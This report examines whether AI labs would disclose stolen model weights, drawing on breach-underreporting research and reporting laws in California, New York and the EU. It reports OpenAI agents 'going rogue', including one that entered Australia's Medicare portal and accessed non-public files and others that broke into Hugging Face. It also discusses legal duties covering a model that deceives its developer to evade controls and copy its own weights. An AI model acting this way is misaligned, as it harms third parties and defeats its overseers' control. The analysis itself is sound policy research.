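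On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint advisory on distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory named six Chinese companies, including all four that Anthropic had accused, and dated the campaigns to at least late 2024. Anthropic had published its first list of companies more than six months earlier, without waiting for the government to accuse them.

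Publishing served Anthropic's interests. In its February account, the company used the campaigns to defend export controls on AI chips, a policy it has long supported. It argued that people were wrong to treat Chinese labs' progress as proof that the controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on copying American models. That accusation may well be right.

The disclosures were somewhat embarrassing, since Anthropic had to admit that tens of thousands of fake accounts had got past its checks, and Ritter's comment shows that investors might have taken the news badly. But the main wrongdoer was a foreign competitor, and nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. A lab's willingness to publish this kind of story is therefore very weak evidence of whether it would admit to losing its weights.

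### OpenAI's agents and the Australian breach

OpenAI has recently disclosed failures of its own. In September 2026 it released six reports of AI agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. It rated two of the latest four as "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

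One breach shows how such a delay builds up. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's account that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's statement. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing its agents' earlier behaviour, because other agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

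OpenAI took about 58 of the 84 days to detect the breach and about 26 to disclose it. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The criticism is fair, but even if OpenAI had told Australia on the day it found the breach, the warning would have come about two months late.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its reason for waiting is the lawyers' argument for getting the facts straight. That argument is weak here because OpenAI could have told the Australians which portal was involved without a finished report, and they could then have checked their own systems immediately.

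OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. It sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that officials checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays and worries in Canberra. The acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. The government made the breach public about two weeks after the email.

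A lab that wanted to report stolen weights could easily make the same mistake. It should know in advance which official to call, and that official should know how to respond.

### Does this record predict candour about stolen weights?

The most useful cases for comparison differ in how quickly the lab spoke and whose failings its disclosure revealed.

| Event | When the lab knew | When it told someone outside | Main failing that disclosure would reveal |
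|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of research discussions from OpenAI | By April 2023 | No known disclosure before the newspaper report of July 2024 | OpenAI's security |
| Distillation of Claude by Alibaba, as alleged by Anthropic | By 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Alibaba's conduct |
| OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal | Mid-August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | OpenAI's control of its agents |

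Anthropic reported a competitor's misconduct within days. OpenAI took almost four weeks to report its own agent's misconduct, and it apparently never voluntarily disclosed the theft of its secrets. This is the pattern one would expect from companies protecting their reputations, but three cases at two companies can't establish a rule.

The 19 published cases are the best evidence that OpenAI has become more open since 2023. Many companies would have kept at least some of them quiet. However, when a lab's agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation may find traces in its own records and go public, which gives the lab a strong reason to speak first. The break-in at Hugging Face had also drawn attention to OpenAI's agents before OpenAI released its first reports under the new framework.

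A theft of weights might leave no such traces outside the lab, and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Announcing the theft would reveal a security failure that the lab could never fully repair, and might give officials a reason to restrict its next model. The lab would therefore have stronger motives for silence than in the agent cases, and a lower risk of exposure.

Labs have nevertheless made silence harder to defend than it was for OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic has argued publicly that even distilled copies of its models threaten national security, because they probably lack the original's safeguards and could end up in military or surveillance systems. A stolen original would be at least as dangerous, so Anthropic could hardly claim later that the government had no need to know. It also has government contacts from its dealings with the authorities over distillation. If a lab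 confirmed that a foreign state had taken its weights, it would probably tell security agencies in confidence, even if it told the public much later or never. A lab could more easily dismiss the theft of a research idea from a chat channel as unimportant, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023.

The best evidence of a lab's candour would be its admission of a security failure that no outsider could have discovered. Anthropic's report of an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters comes fairly close, since the company could have fixed the filter and said nothing. But announcing that somebody had copied its best model would hurt the company much more than that admission did.

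## How often breaches go unreported, and what silence tells us

Companies in every industry have reasons to hide breaches, and researchers have tried to measure how often they do. This is hard because usually only the company knows about a breach it hides. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divides breaches into four levels. Victims never notice breaches at the lowest level. They notice those at the second level but tell nobody, and they report those at the third to customers or officials without the news spreading. Breaches at the top level become public knowledge, and only these appear in public databases.

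The rates below are shares of the breaches that somebody noticed, because no method counts undetected breaches. The rates also differ in who must be told before a breach counts as reported. Police figures count a company that told only the police as having reported the breach, even though the public heard nothing.

### Surveys of victims

The simplest way to estimate how often breaches go unreported is to ask the victims. DSIT, the British government's technology department, surveyed 2,112 businesses in late 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Among those that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, 40% had reported their most disruptive one to somebody outside the organisation. Of those that had not, 72% said it was not significant enough to report, and 10% said they did not know whom to tell.

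Most of the businesses that thought their breaches too minor to report were probably right. Half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves after a serious theft. In follow-up interviews, organisations told DSIT that they would report serious incidents, and the main triggers seemed to be the exposure of personal data or a large financial loss. The theft of a research file might cause neither, at least at first.

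The businesses that did report a breach rarely told the authorities. Among the 204 that told someone other than an IT contractor or parent company, 26% told a bank or card company, 6% told the police and 5% told customers. Fewer than one in 200 told the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations deal with serious attacks.

Employees may be more open about breaches than their employers. In a survey by the security software company Bitdefender of about 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries, about half had experienced a breach or security incident in the past year (Sussman, 2026, *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*). Of those, 55.2% said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when the company should have disclosed it. The equivalent figures were 42.0% in 2023 and 57.6% in 2025.

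A request for confidentiality does not prove a cover-up, because managers often want staff to keep quiet while lawyers prepare a statement, and an engineer may be wrong about what the company has to report. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, nearly a third of respondents in the 2023 survey said they had kept a breach confidential when told to. The trend is also doubtful, because Bitdefender described the 2025 figure as a share of everyone surveyed, whereas Sussman describes the 2026 figure as a share of people with a recent breach. Bitdefender also sells protection against breaches, so it benefits from alarming results.

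### Counting victims without asking them

In 2022, FBI agents got inside the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and spent seven months giving decryption keys to victims. This let the bureau compare the gang's list of victims with the reports it had received. Its director, Christopher Wray, estimated that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement, PBS reported. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, which may behave differently from technology companies. But ransomware victims almost always notice the attack, so the 20% mostly reflects how willing they were to report it.

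Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, used a technique that biologists use to count animals. If a biologist marks 50 fish, returns them to a lake and finds marks on half of the next catch, the lake probably holds about 100 fish. Meurs and colleagues compared three lists of ransomware attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022, taken from police reports, the country's leading incident response firm and the websites where criminals name victims who don't pay. They used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many attacks were on none of them.

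The researchers estimated that companies with more than 250 employees suffered 138 attacks, of which 57, or 41%, appeared on at least one of three lists, including the police reports. For medium-sized companies the share was 40%. Some of these attacks appear only on the other two lists, although the paper's abstract describes the percentages as the shares reported to the police. By the researchers' counts, the police reports include 48 of the 138 attacks on large companies and 75 of the 219 on medium-sized ones, or roughly 35% of each group. For large companies, that share could be anywhere from about 27% to 43%, given the statistical uncertainty in the number of attacks that appear on none of the lists.

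A cruder check gives a higher reporting rate. Criminals named 40 of these large and medium-sized companies on their websites, and 24 of the 40 (60%) had gone to the police. However, a company has less reason to hide an attack that criminals are about to publicise.

Bisogni and colleagues looked for breaches that American companies had reported but few people knew about. They compared states with different rules, assuming that companies in the same industry suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. States whose attorney general published companies' notification letters had 43% more publicly known breaches. States that excused companies from notifying anyone when they judged harm unlikely had 21% fewer. They calculated that if every state had adopted the most open rules, the public would have learned of 1,264 breaches in 2015 instead of 781.

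By that estimate, about 38% of the breaches that could have become public did not. The comparison covers only personal data, and it omits breaches that companies hid by breaking even the strictest rules.

### Attacks that outsiders exposed

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) uses share prices to study concealment. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, sorted by how the public found out. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases an outsider exposed an attack that the company had known about for at least two days but had not disclosed. In the remaining 86 cases an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial.

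Excluding the immaterial cases, companies had withheld 47 of 190 attacks, or about 25%. This is probably a minimum, because the data omit any attacks that companies are still hiding.

The researchers then measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market.

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Share price after three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
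| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity score, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |

Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose mild attacks and hide serious ones. The share prices fit this conclusion well. The severity scores and damage estimates also support it, but less strongly, because chance could more easily explain the differences they show.

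Another explanation is that outsiders find serious attacks more easily than minor ones. If companies hid large and small attacks equally often, but journalists and customers noticed mainly the large ones, the attacks exposed by outsiders would still look worse than those the companies disclosed. The researchers' result held after they corrected for differences between industries in how often breaches become known, but that correction does not cover differences between large and small attacks within an industry. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself. The researchers tested for this too, but the estimated effect changed sign between the three-day and 30-day periods, so the test is largely inconclusive.

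Their best-known result is an estimate of when managers choose to speak. It starts from the idea that investors lower a silent company's share price a little, in case it is hiding something. If they see a probability *q* that it is hiding an attack, and hidden attacks reduce a company's value by *L* on average, the discount is *q* × *L*. A manager who cares about the share price gains by disclosing an attack only if the damage is smaller than this discount. The largest loss worth disclosing, *D*, therefore equals *q* × *L*, which gives

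*q* = *D* / *L*

The researchers set *L* at 3.56%, the fall after outsiders exposed an attack. Nobody can observe *D* directly, but if disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and *D*, then *D* is twice their average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing *D* by *L* gives 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already see a 40% chance that they are hiding one.

The 40% figure is the level of suspicion at which disclosing an attack starts to benefit a company. It is not the share of attacks that companies disclose, and the study doesn't estimate what share of all attacks they hide.

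The 40% estimate is also rough. Using three-day prices raises it to 45%, and using the companies' own damage estimates raises it to 69%. Without the assumption that disclosed losses are evenly spread, the minimum is 20%. The 0.72% fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if the true average fall were zero, the estimate would be zero too, although the researchers report that their estimate is reliably above zero. The general finding that managers have little reason to admit a serious attack nobody suspects deserves more confidence than any particular percentage.

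Some of the study's other results are more encouraging about AI labs. High-technology companies made up 22% of the disclosing group and 9% of the withholding group. Disclosing companies were also followed by more stock-market analysts, an average of 14 compared with 10, and labs get a great deal of outside attention. But companies whose top executives held more shares and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies.

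A follow-up study partly supports the account of managers' motives. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld news of attacks, and less of it where state law clearly required companies to report. That suggests some managers expected the share price to fall when the news came out.

Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that share prices drop when the public first learns that hackers have broken into a company. The market reaction was short-lived, but the attacks affected companies' policies for up to five years. These results are harder to reconcile with the small price falls that Amir and colleagues measured for disclosed attacks. If disclosed attacks cost companies more than Amir and colleagues measured, disclosed and hidden attacks are more alike than they thought, and their 40% estimate is too low. Neither later study repeats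 the calculation.

### Operation Aurora

Most of these figures come from cases of ransomware and stolen personal data. Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against dozens of large companies in 2009, more closely resembles a theft of weights, because the intruders were after source code and other intellectual property.

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009 and announced it about four weeks later. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) said the attack came from China and resulted in the theft of the company's intellectual property. It also said that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted, but did not name them. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a software foundation's catalogue of attacks, puts the total at more than 34 organisations, including Adobe, Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley, Dow Chemical and Rackspace.

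Few of the other companies followed Google in speaking publicly. Adobe announced an attack on the same day, Rackspace soon acknowledged one, and Juniper Networks said it was investigating. If no others spoke, the total including Google was four of about 34 companies, or 12%. The attack on Morgan Stanley became public in 2011, after hackers published emails stolen from a security company that worked for the bank.

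At least some of the silent companies had been told they were infected. iSEC Partners, a security firm that investigated the attack for several victims, says Google notified more than 30 other companies. Google had also made disclosure easier by being the first to admit that the same attackers had stolen from it, so no other company would have looked uniquely careless.

The count is rough. Some companies on the list may have found an infection but no theft, and some may have reported confidentially to the government. iSEC Partners adds that later investigations found over one hundred possible targets, though it was unclear how closely those attacks were related. Four out of a hundred would be 4%. The case also predates most of today's disclosure rules. But it is one of the very few in which outsiders learned roughly how many companies an espionage campaign had hit without relying on each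 company to disclose it, and the great majority said nothing publicly.

Google also had a particular reason to disclose the attacks. The attackers had targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists as well, and Google (2010) cited the attacks as one of its reasons for no longer censoring search results in China. A company with no such political decision to explain might have kept quiet like the others.

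### Stolen secrets and stolen customer records

Nobody seems to have measured separately how often companies report stolen trade secrets. About three-quarters of the attacks in Amir and colleagues' sample exposed confidential records such as passwords, card numbers and medical histories. The researchers grouped theft of intellectual property with attacks that knock a website offline, and that combined category has only 58 cases.

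Companies probably report stolen secrets less often than stolen customer records. When hackers take customer records, outsiders can find out without the company telling them. Customers see strange charges, banks trace the fraud to one shop, and criminals advertise the data for sale. The journalist Brian Krebs was the first to uncover breaches at Adobe, Target and Neiman Marcus, according to a newspaper profile quoted on his website (Krebs 2014). Bisogni and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of consumers had heard about a breach from another source before the official notice arrived.

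Breaches that affect more people also seem more likely to become public. In states where companies had to notify neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, the press could learn of a breach mainly from customers. The median publicly known breach there involved 2,929 records. The median was lower in states where the attorney general published the notification letters, presumably because small breaches also came to light. A theft of model weights need not expose any customer's records, so there may be no letters and no affected customers to alert the press.

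A company may also reason as OpenAI's executives did in 2023, and see less need to announce a theft that exposes no customer information.

Even a lab that told its government about stolen weights in confidence might never tell the public.

### How far silence should lower the estimate

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. This is some evidence that no theft has happened, but its strength depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public.

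Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have stolen weights from 200 of 1,000 labs, so the prior chance of a past theft at any one lab is 20%. Suppose also that labs detect half of all thefts and publicly disclose 30% of those they detect. Then 15% of thefts become public, or 30 of the 200. Of the 970 labs with no publicly known theft, 170 have had their weights stolen, which is about 17.5%. A lab's silence therefore lowers the estimated chance of a past theft there by only 2.5 percentage points.

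If 90% of thefts became public, we would know about 180 of the 200. Only 20 of the 820 silent labs would have lost their weights, so the estimate would fall to about 2.4%.

| Invented assumptions | Chance that a theft becomes public | Estimate after silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Labs detect 50% and disclose 10% of those | 5% | 19.2% |
| Labs detect 50% and disclose 30% of those | 15% | 17.5% |
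| The same, with some leaks | 27% | 15.4% |
| Labs detect every theft and disclose 30% | 30% | 14.9% |
| Labs detect 50% and disclose all of those | 50% | 11.1% |
| Nearly every theft becomes public | 90% | 2.4% |

The 30% estimate for disclosure has the most evidence behind it, but it may be too high. The rates of about 20% for Hive's victims and 35% for Dutch companies are for reports to the police, which usually stay confidential. The rate of public disclosure among the Aurora companies was closer to 12%. Labs in 2026 face more scrutiny than those companies did, which might make them more likely to disclose.

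No comparable evidence supports the 50% detection rate. Dwell-time statistics can't provide it because they cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A lab with excellent monitoring might detect many more thefts, but as the table shows, even perfect detection would lower the estimate only to 14.9% if labs still disclosed 30% of thefts.

The 20% starting point is a judgement, and it affects the result more than any other input. With a 15% chance that a theft would become public, someone who starts at 5% ends at 4.3%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 46%. People who disagree about whether a theft has happened will therefore still disagree after years without an announcement.

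Leaks make it more likely that a theft becomes public even if the lab says nothing. The row with leaks adds seven percentage points to the original 15%, on the assumption that staff expose 20% of the thefts that labs detect and hide. It adds another five on the assumption that thieves or governments reveal 10% of the thefts that labs miss. The 20% and 10% are guesses, though both kinds of disclosure have precedents. Anonymous sources revealed the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, and prosecutors made the thefts from Google public. But a government may also keep a theft secret.

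Breaches also take time to become public. The OpenAI break-in became public about 15 months after executives told the staff, and the Nortel intrusion about eight years after the company found it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research on thousands of American breach notifications, which found that the time between an attack and its report grew significantly longer after 2017. A lack of news about a theft in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than a lack of news about one in 2023. If a theft has a 15% chance of ever becoming public, and only a third of the thefts that become public do so within a year, then a theft a year ago has a 5% chance of being public by now.

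The type of thief affects this calculation most. Suppose the 20% chance of theft consists of a 10% chance that criminals or activists took the weights and a 10% chance that a foreign intelligence service did. Suppose also that criminals or activists would have a 90% chance of publishing the weights or otherwise revealing the theft, while a theft by an intelligence service would have a 5% chance of being exposed. After a long silence, the chance that criminals or activists took the weights falls to about 1%. The chance that an intelligence service took them rises slightly, to 10.5%, because we would expect silence after a successful intelligence operation.

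## What the law makes a lab report today

A lab's silence would be better evidence that nobody had stolen its weights if the law required labs to report thefts. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for the most advanced AI models, and all three mention stolen weights. The two state laws cover a theft only if it leads to an injury or a death. The European rule has no such condition, but it belongs to a voluntary code. Older laws that protect investors, personal data and computer networks also cover some thefts, although they were not written with AI in mind.

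### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold meant to capture only the leading developers. These developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Exfiltration of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

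An intelligence service could therefore copy a lab's best model without triggering any duty to report in California. Even if someone were injured as a result, the reporting deadline might not start for a long time. If the thief used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died, somebody would have to work out that an AI model had helped with the attack, and which model it was, before the lab could discover that it had an incident to report.

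SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, this faster rule has the same gap. A theft of weights does not become a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone, so the rule does not require the developer to report the theft before then.

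The law is stricter about models that misbehave. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have to report within 15 days that a model tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server, but would not have to report the same copy made by a human spy.

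A lab's own financial loss doesn't count either. Another part of the definition covers more than $1 billion in damage to property, including intangible property such as a model, but only if the damage comes from the model doing something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The law also excludes falls in a company's share price.

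SB 53 may still indirectly require labs to report some harmless thefts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, and the state can penalise them for not following it. A lab that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights would break the law if it didn't report one, so a cautious lawyer would advise against making that promise.

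### New York's RAISE Act

New York briefly had a much broader rule, the first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) covered incidents including theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of a frontier model's weights. To be reportable, an incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm" (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but it did not have to cause that harm.

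A lab might have argued that the theft of an ordinary chatbot did not raise that risk, but it would have had trouble arguing this about a model it had placed under extra security because the model might help people make weapons. The first version would therefore probably have covered the thefts that matter most to the public.

When Hochul signed the bill, she had already agreed with the legislature to change it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so it was in force for little more than a week, if at all.

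The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definition, including the words "results in death or bodily injury". This made the rule clearer, mainly by excluding most thefts. Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, since developers could disagree about what counts as evidence of an increased risk, but a duty to report every theft of a frontier model's weights would have been even more specific.

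New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit one of the marked differences from California's law. The 72 hours start when the lab determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

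The state could also widen the rule without a new statute. The amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DWT notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, and that California's law gives its agency narrower rule-making power. The office could conceivably require labs to report every theft of weights, though a lab might challenge this in court on the grounds that the legislature had just narrowed the definition.

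The federal government may challenge or override both state laws. An executive order by President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a later White House framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. DWT considers the California and New York laws possible prime targets. But the order cannot repeal a state law, and as of December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides these two or creates a federal duty to report stolen weights.

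### The EU's code of practice

The EU has the clearest rule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. They must report even if they only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it was.

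The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or "associated assets" from their secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Because access alone counts, a lab would have to report even if it couldn't tell whether the intruder had copied the weights.

The first report can be incomplete, so an unfinished investigation, which was OpenAI's excuse over the Medicare breach, would not justify delaying it. The report covers the dates, the chain of events, the lab's response and what the lab does not yet know. The lab then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

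| | California, SB 53 | New York, first version | New York, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights counts if | it results in death or bodily injury | it shows an increased risk of critical harm | it results in death or bodily injury | anyone unauthorised accesses or transfers the weights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 5 days from awareness, including reasonable suspicion |
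| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Publication | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No specific rule | Confidential; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Confidential under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the code; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act |
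| Start | 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Act's duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

The penalties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law fines them for failing to do so. Both states can share reports listed as "confidential" in the table with other parts of government.

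Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on stolen weights. Meta refused to sign.

### What the AI Act itself requires

The AI Act is binding whether or not a company signs the code. It requires the developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must also protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

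But the act defines a serious incident by its results. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include stolen weights. A lab could argue that the theft harmed no property because the original file is intact. The Commission could reply that a secret model loses much of its value once someone else has it.

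A company that signed the code could still try this argument, since under the code the act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. The argument looks weak for a signatory, because the code explicitly mentions the exfiltration of weights and is meant to be read in light of its purpose. It is much stronger for a company that never signed, such as Meta.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

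The power to demand information may matter most for a hidden theft. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the act, the Commission can fine a developer that answers such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A lab might persuade itself that a theft was not a serious incident and so need not be reported. It would find it harder to justify staying silent if the office asked directly whether anybody had gained unauthorised access to its weights.

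The office has few people to ask such questions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. 高雅 also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, but OpenAI had signed the code, so the episode reflects badly on the code.

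### What investors must hear

If the public learned of a harmless theft, it would most likely be through American securities law. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of determining that the incident is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says the company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The rule has applied since December 2023, and anyone can read the filings.

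The rule covers only companies with publicly traded securities. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft were already covered, and Anthropic has been since its shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026.

Anthropic would find it hard to call the theft of its best model immaterial, because its business is selling access to models. It has also told investors that it delayed training to protect its weights, so it could hardly tell them that losing the weights was unimportant. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could more plausibly argue that the theft of one model made little difference to its shareholders.

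The four days begin when the company decides that the theft is material, not when it discovers the theft, and the rule requires only that it decide "without unreasonable delay". A company that has not yet decided can publish a notice under another heading, Item 8.01, which has no deadline. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide by the data company sec-api.io, cites Upbound Group, which used that heading in 2026 for incidents it considered immaterial and said it would reassess them if the facts changed.

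A company that doesn't yet know what the thief took must still meet the deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* explains that the company must then amend its first filing within four business days of obtaining information it lacked when it filed. River Financial Corp, a bank, reported an incident on 25 June 2026 and then filed three amendments, according to the sec-api.io guide.

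A company can delay its filing by up to 30 days if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay by up to another 30 days and, in extraordinary cases, by up to a further 60 on national-security grounds. The SEC must agree to any longer delay. Officials might well want a delay if a foreign state had stolen a frontier model. But the company has to tell the Justice Department about the theft to get one, so the government would still know.

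Five banking trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind or significantly narrow the rule, according to the legal site freewritings.law. If the SEC rescinded it, a listed lab would still have to avoid misleading investors, but it would no longer have a fixed deadline for telling them about a theft.

### Laws on personal data

Most breach notification laws protect people whose data a company has lost. Every US state has such a law, which typically applies when someone obtains a person's name together with something like a social security, driving licence or bank account number. California and New York give companies 30 days to tell the people affected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if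 the risk to them is high. The maximum fine for failing to do either is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches to the authority.

It is not obvious whether model weights count as personal data. Models memorise some of their training text, which may include names, addresses and other private details, and a thief with the weights can search for them without the lab's filters. The EU's data protection authorities said jointly in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case. Hamburg's authority had argued earlier that year that large language models do not store personal data.

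If the first view prevails, a theft of weights might trigger a 72-hour report under the GDPR. The report would go to a privacy regulator and would cover the risk that the model could output personal data, such as somebody's address, rather than the risk to national security.

### Laws on computer networks

The EU's NIS2 directive on the security of important services requires companies in listed industries to send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. The largest fines are €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

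The industries listed in NIS2 include cloud computing and data centres but not AI development as such. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, a 2024 Commission regulation treats an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Secret model weights would almost certainly qualify as trade secrets. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud services in Europe, so NIS2 could give them the shortest deadline in the world for reporting a theft that harmed no one.

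A lab that sells access only to its own models might argue that this is not a cloud service. A company might also argue that its European subsidiary has no duty to report a theft from its American parent's servers. These are large uncertainties, and nobody appears to have tested either argument on stolen weights.

The United States is preparing something similar. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but it has no effect on companies until the cybersecurity agency CISA issues detailed rules. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline, and the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). When the rule takes effect, covered companies will have 72 hours to report an incident after they reasonably believe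 it has happened.

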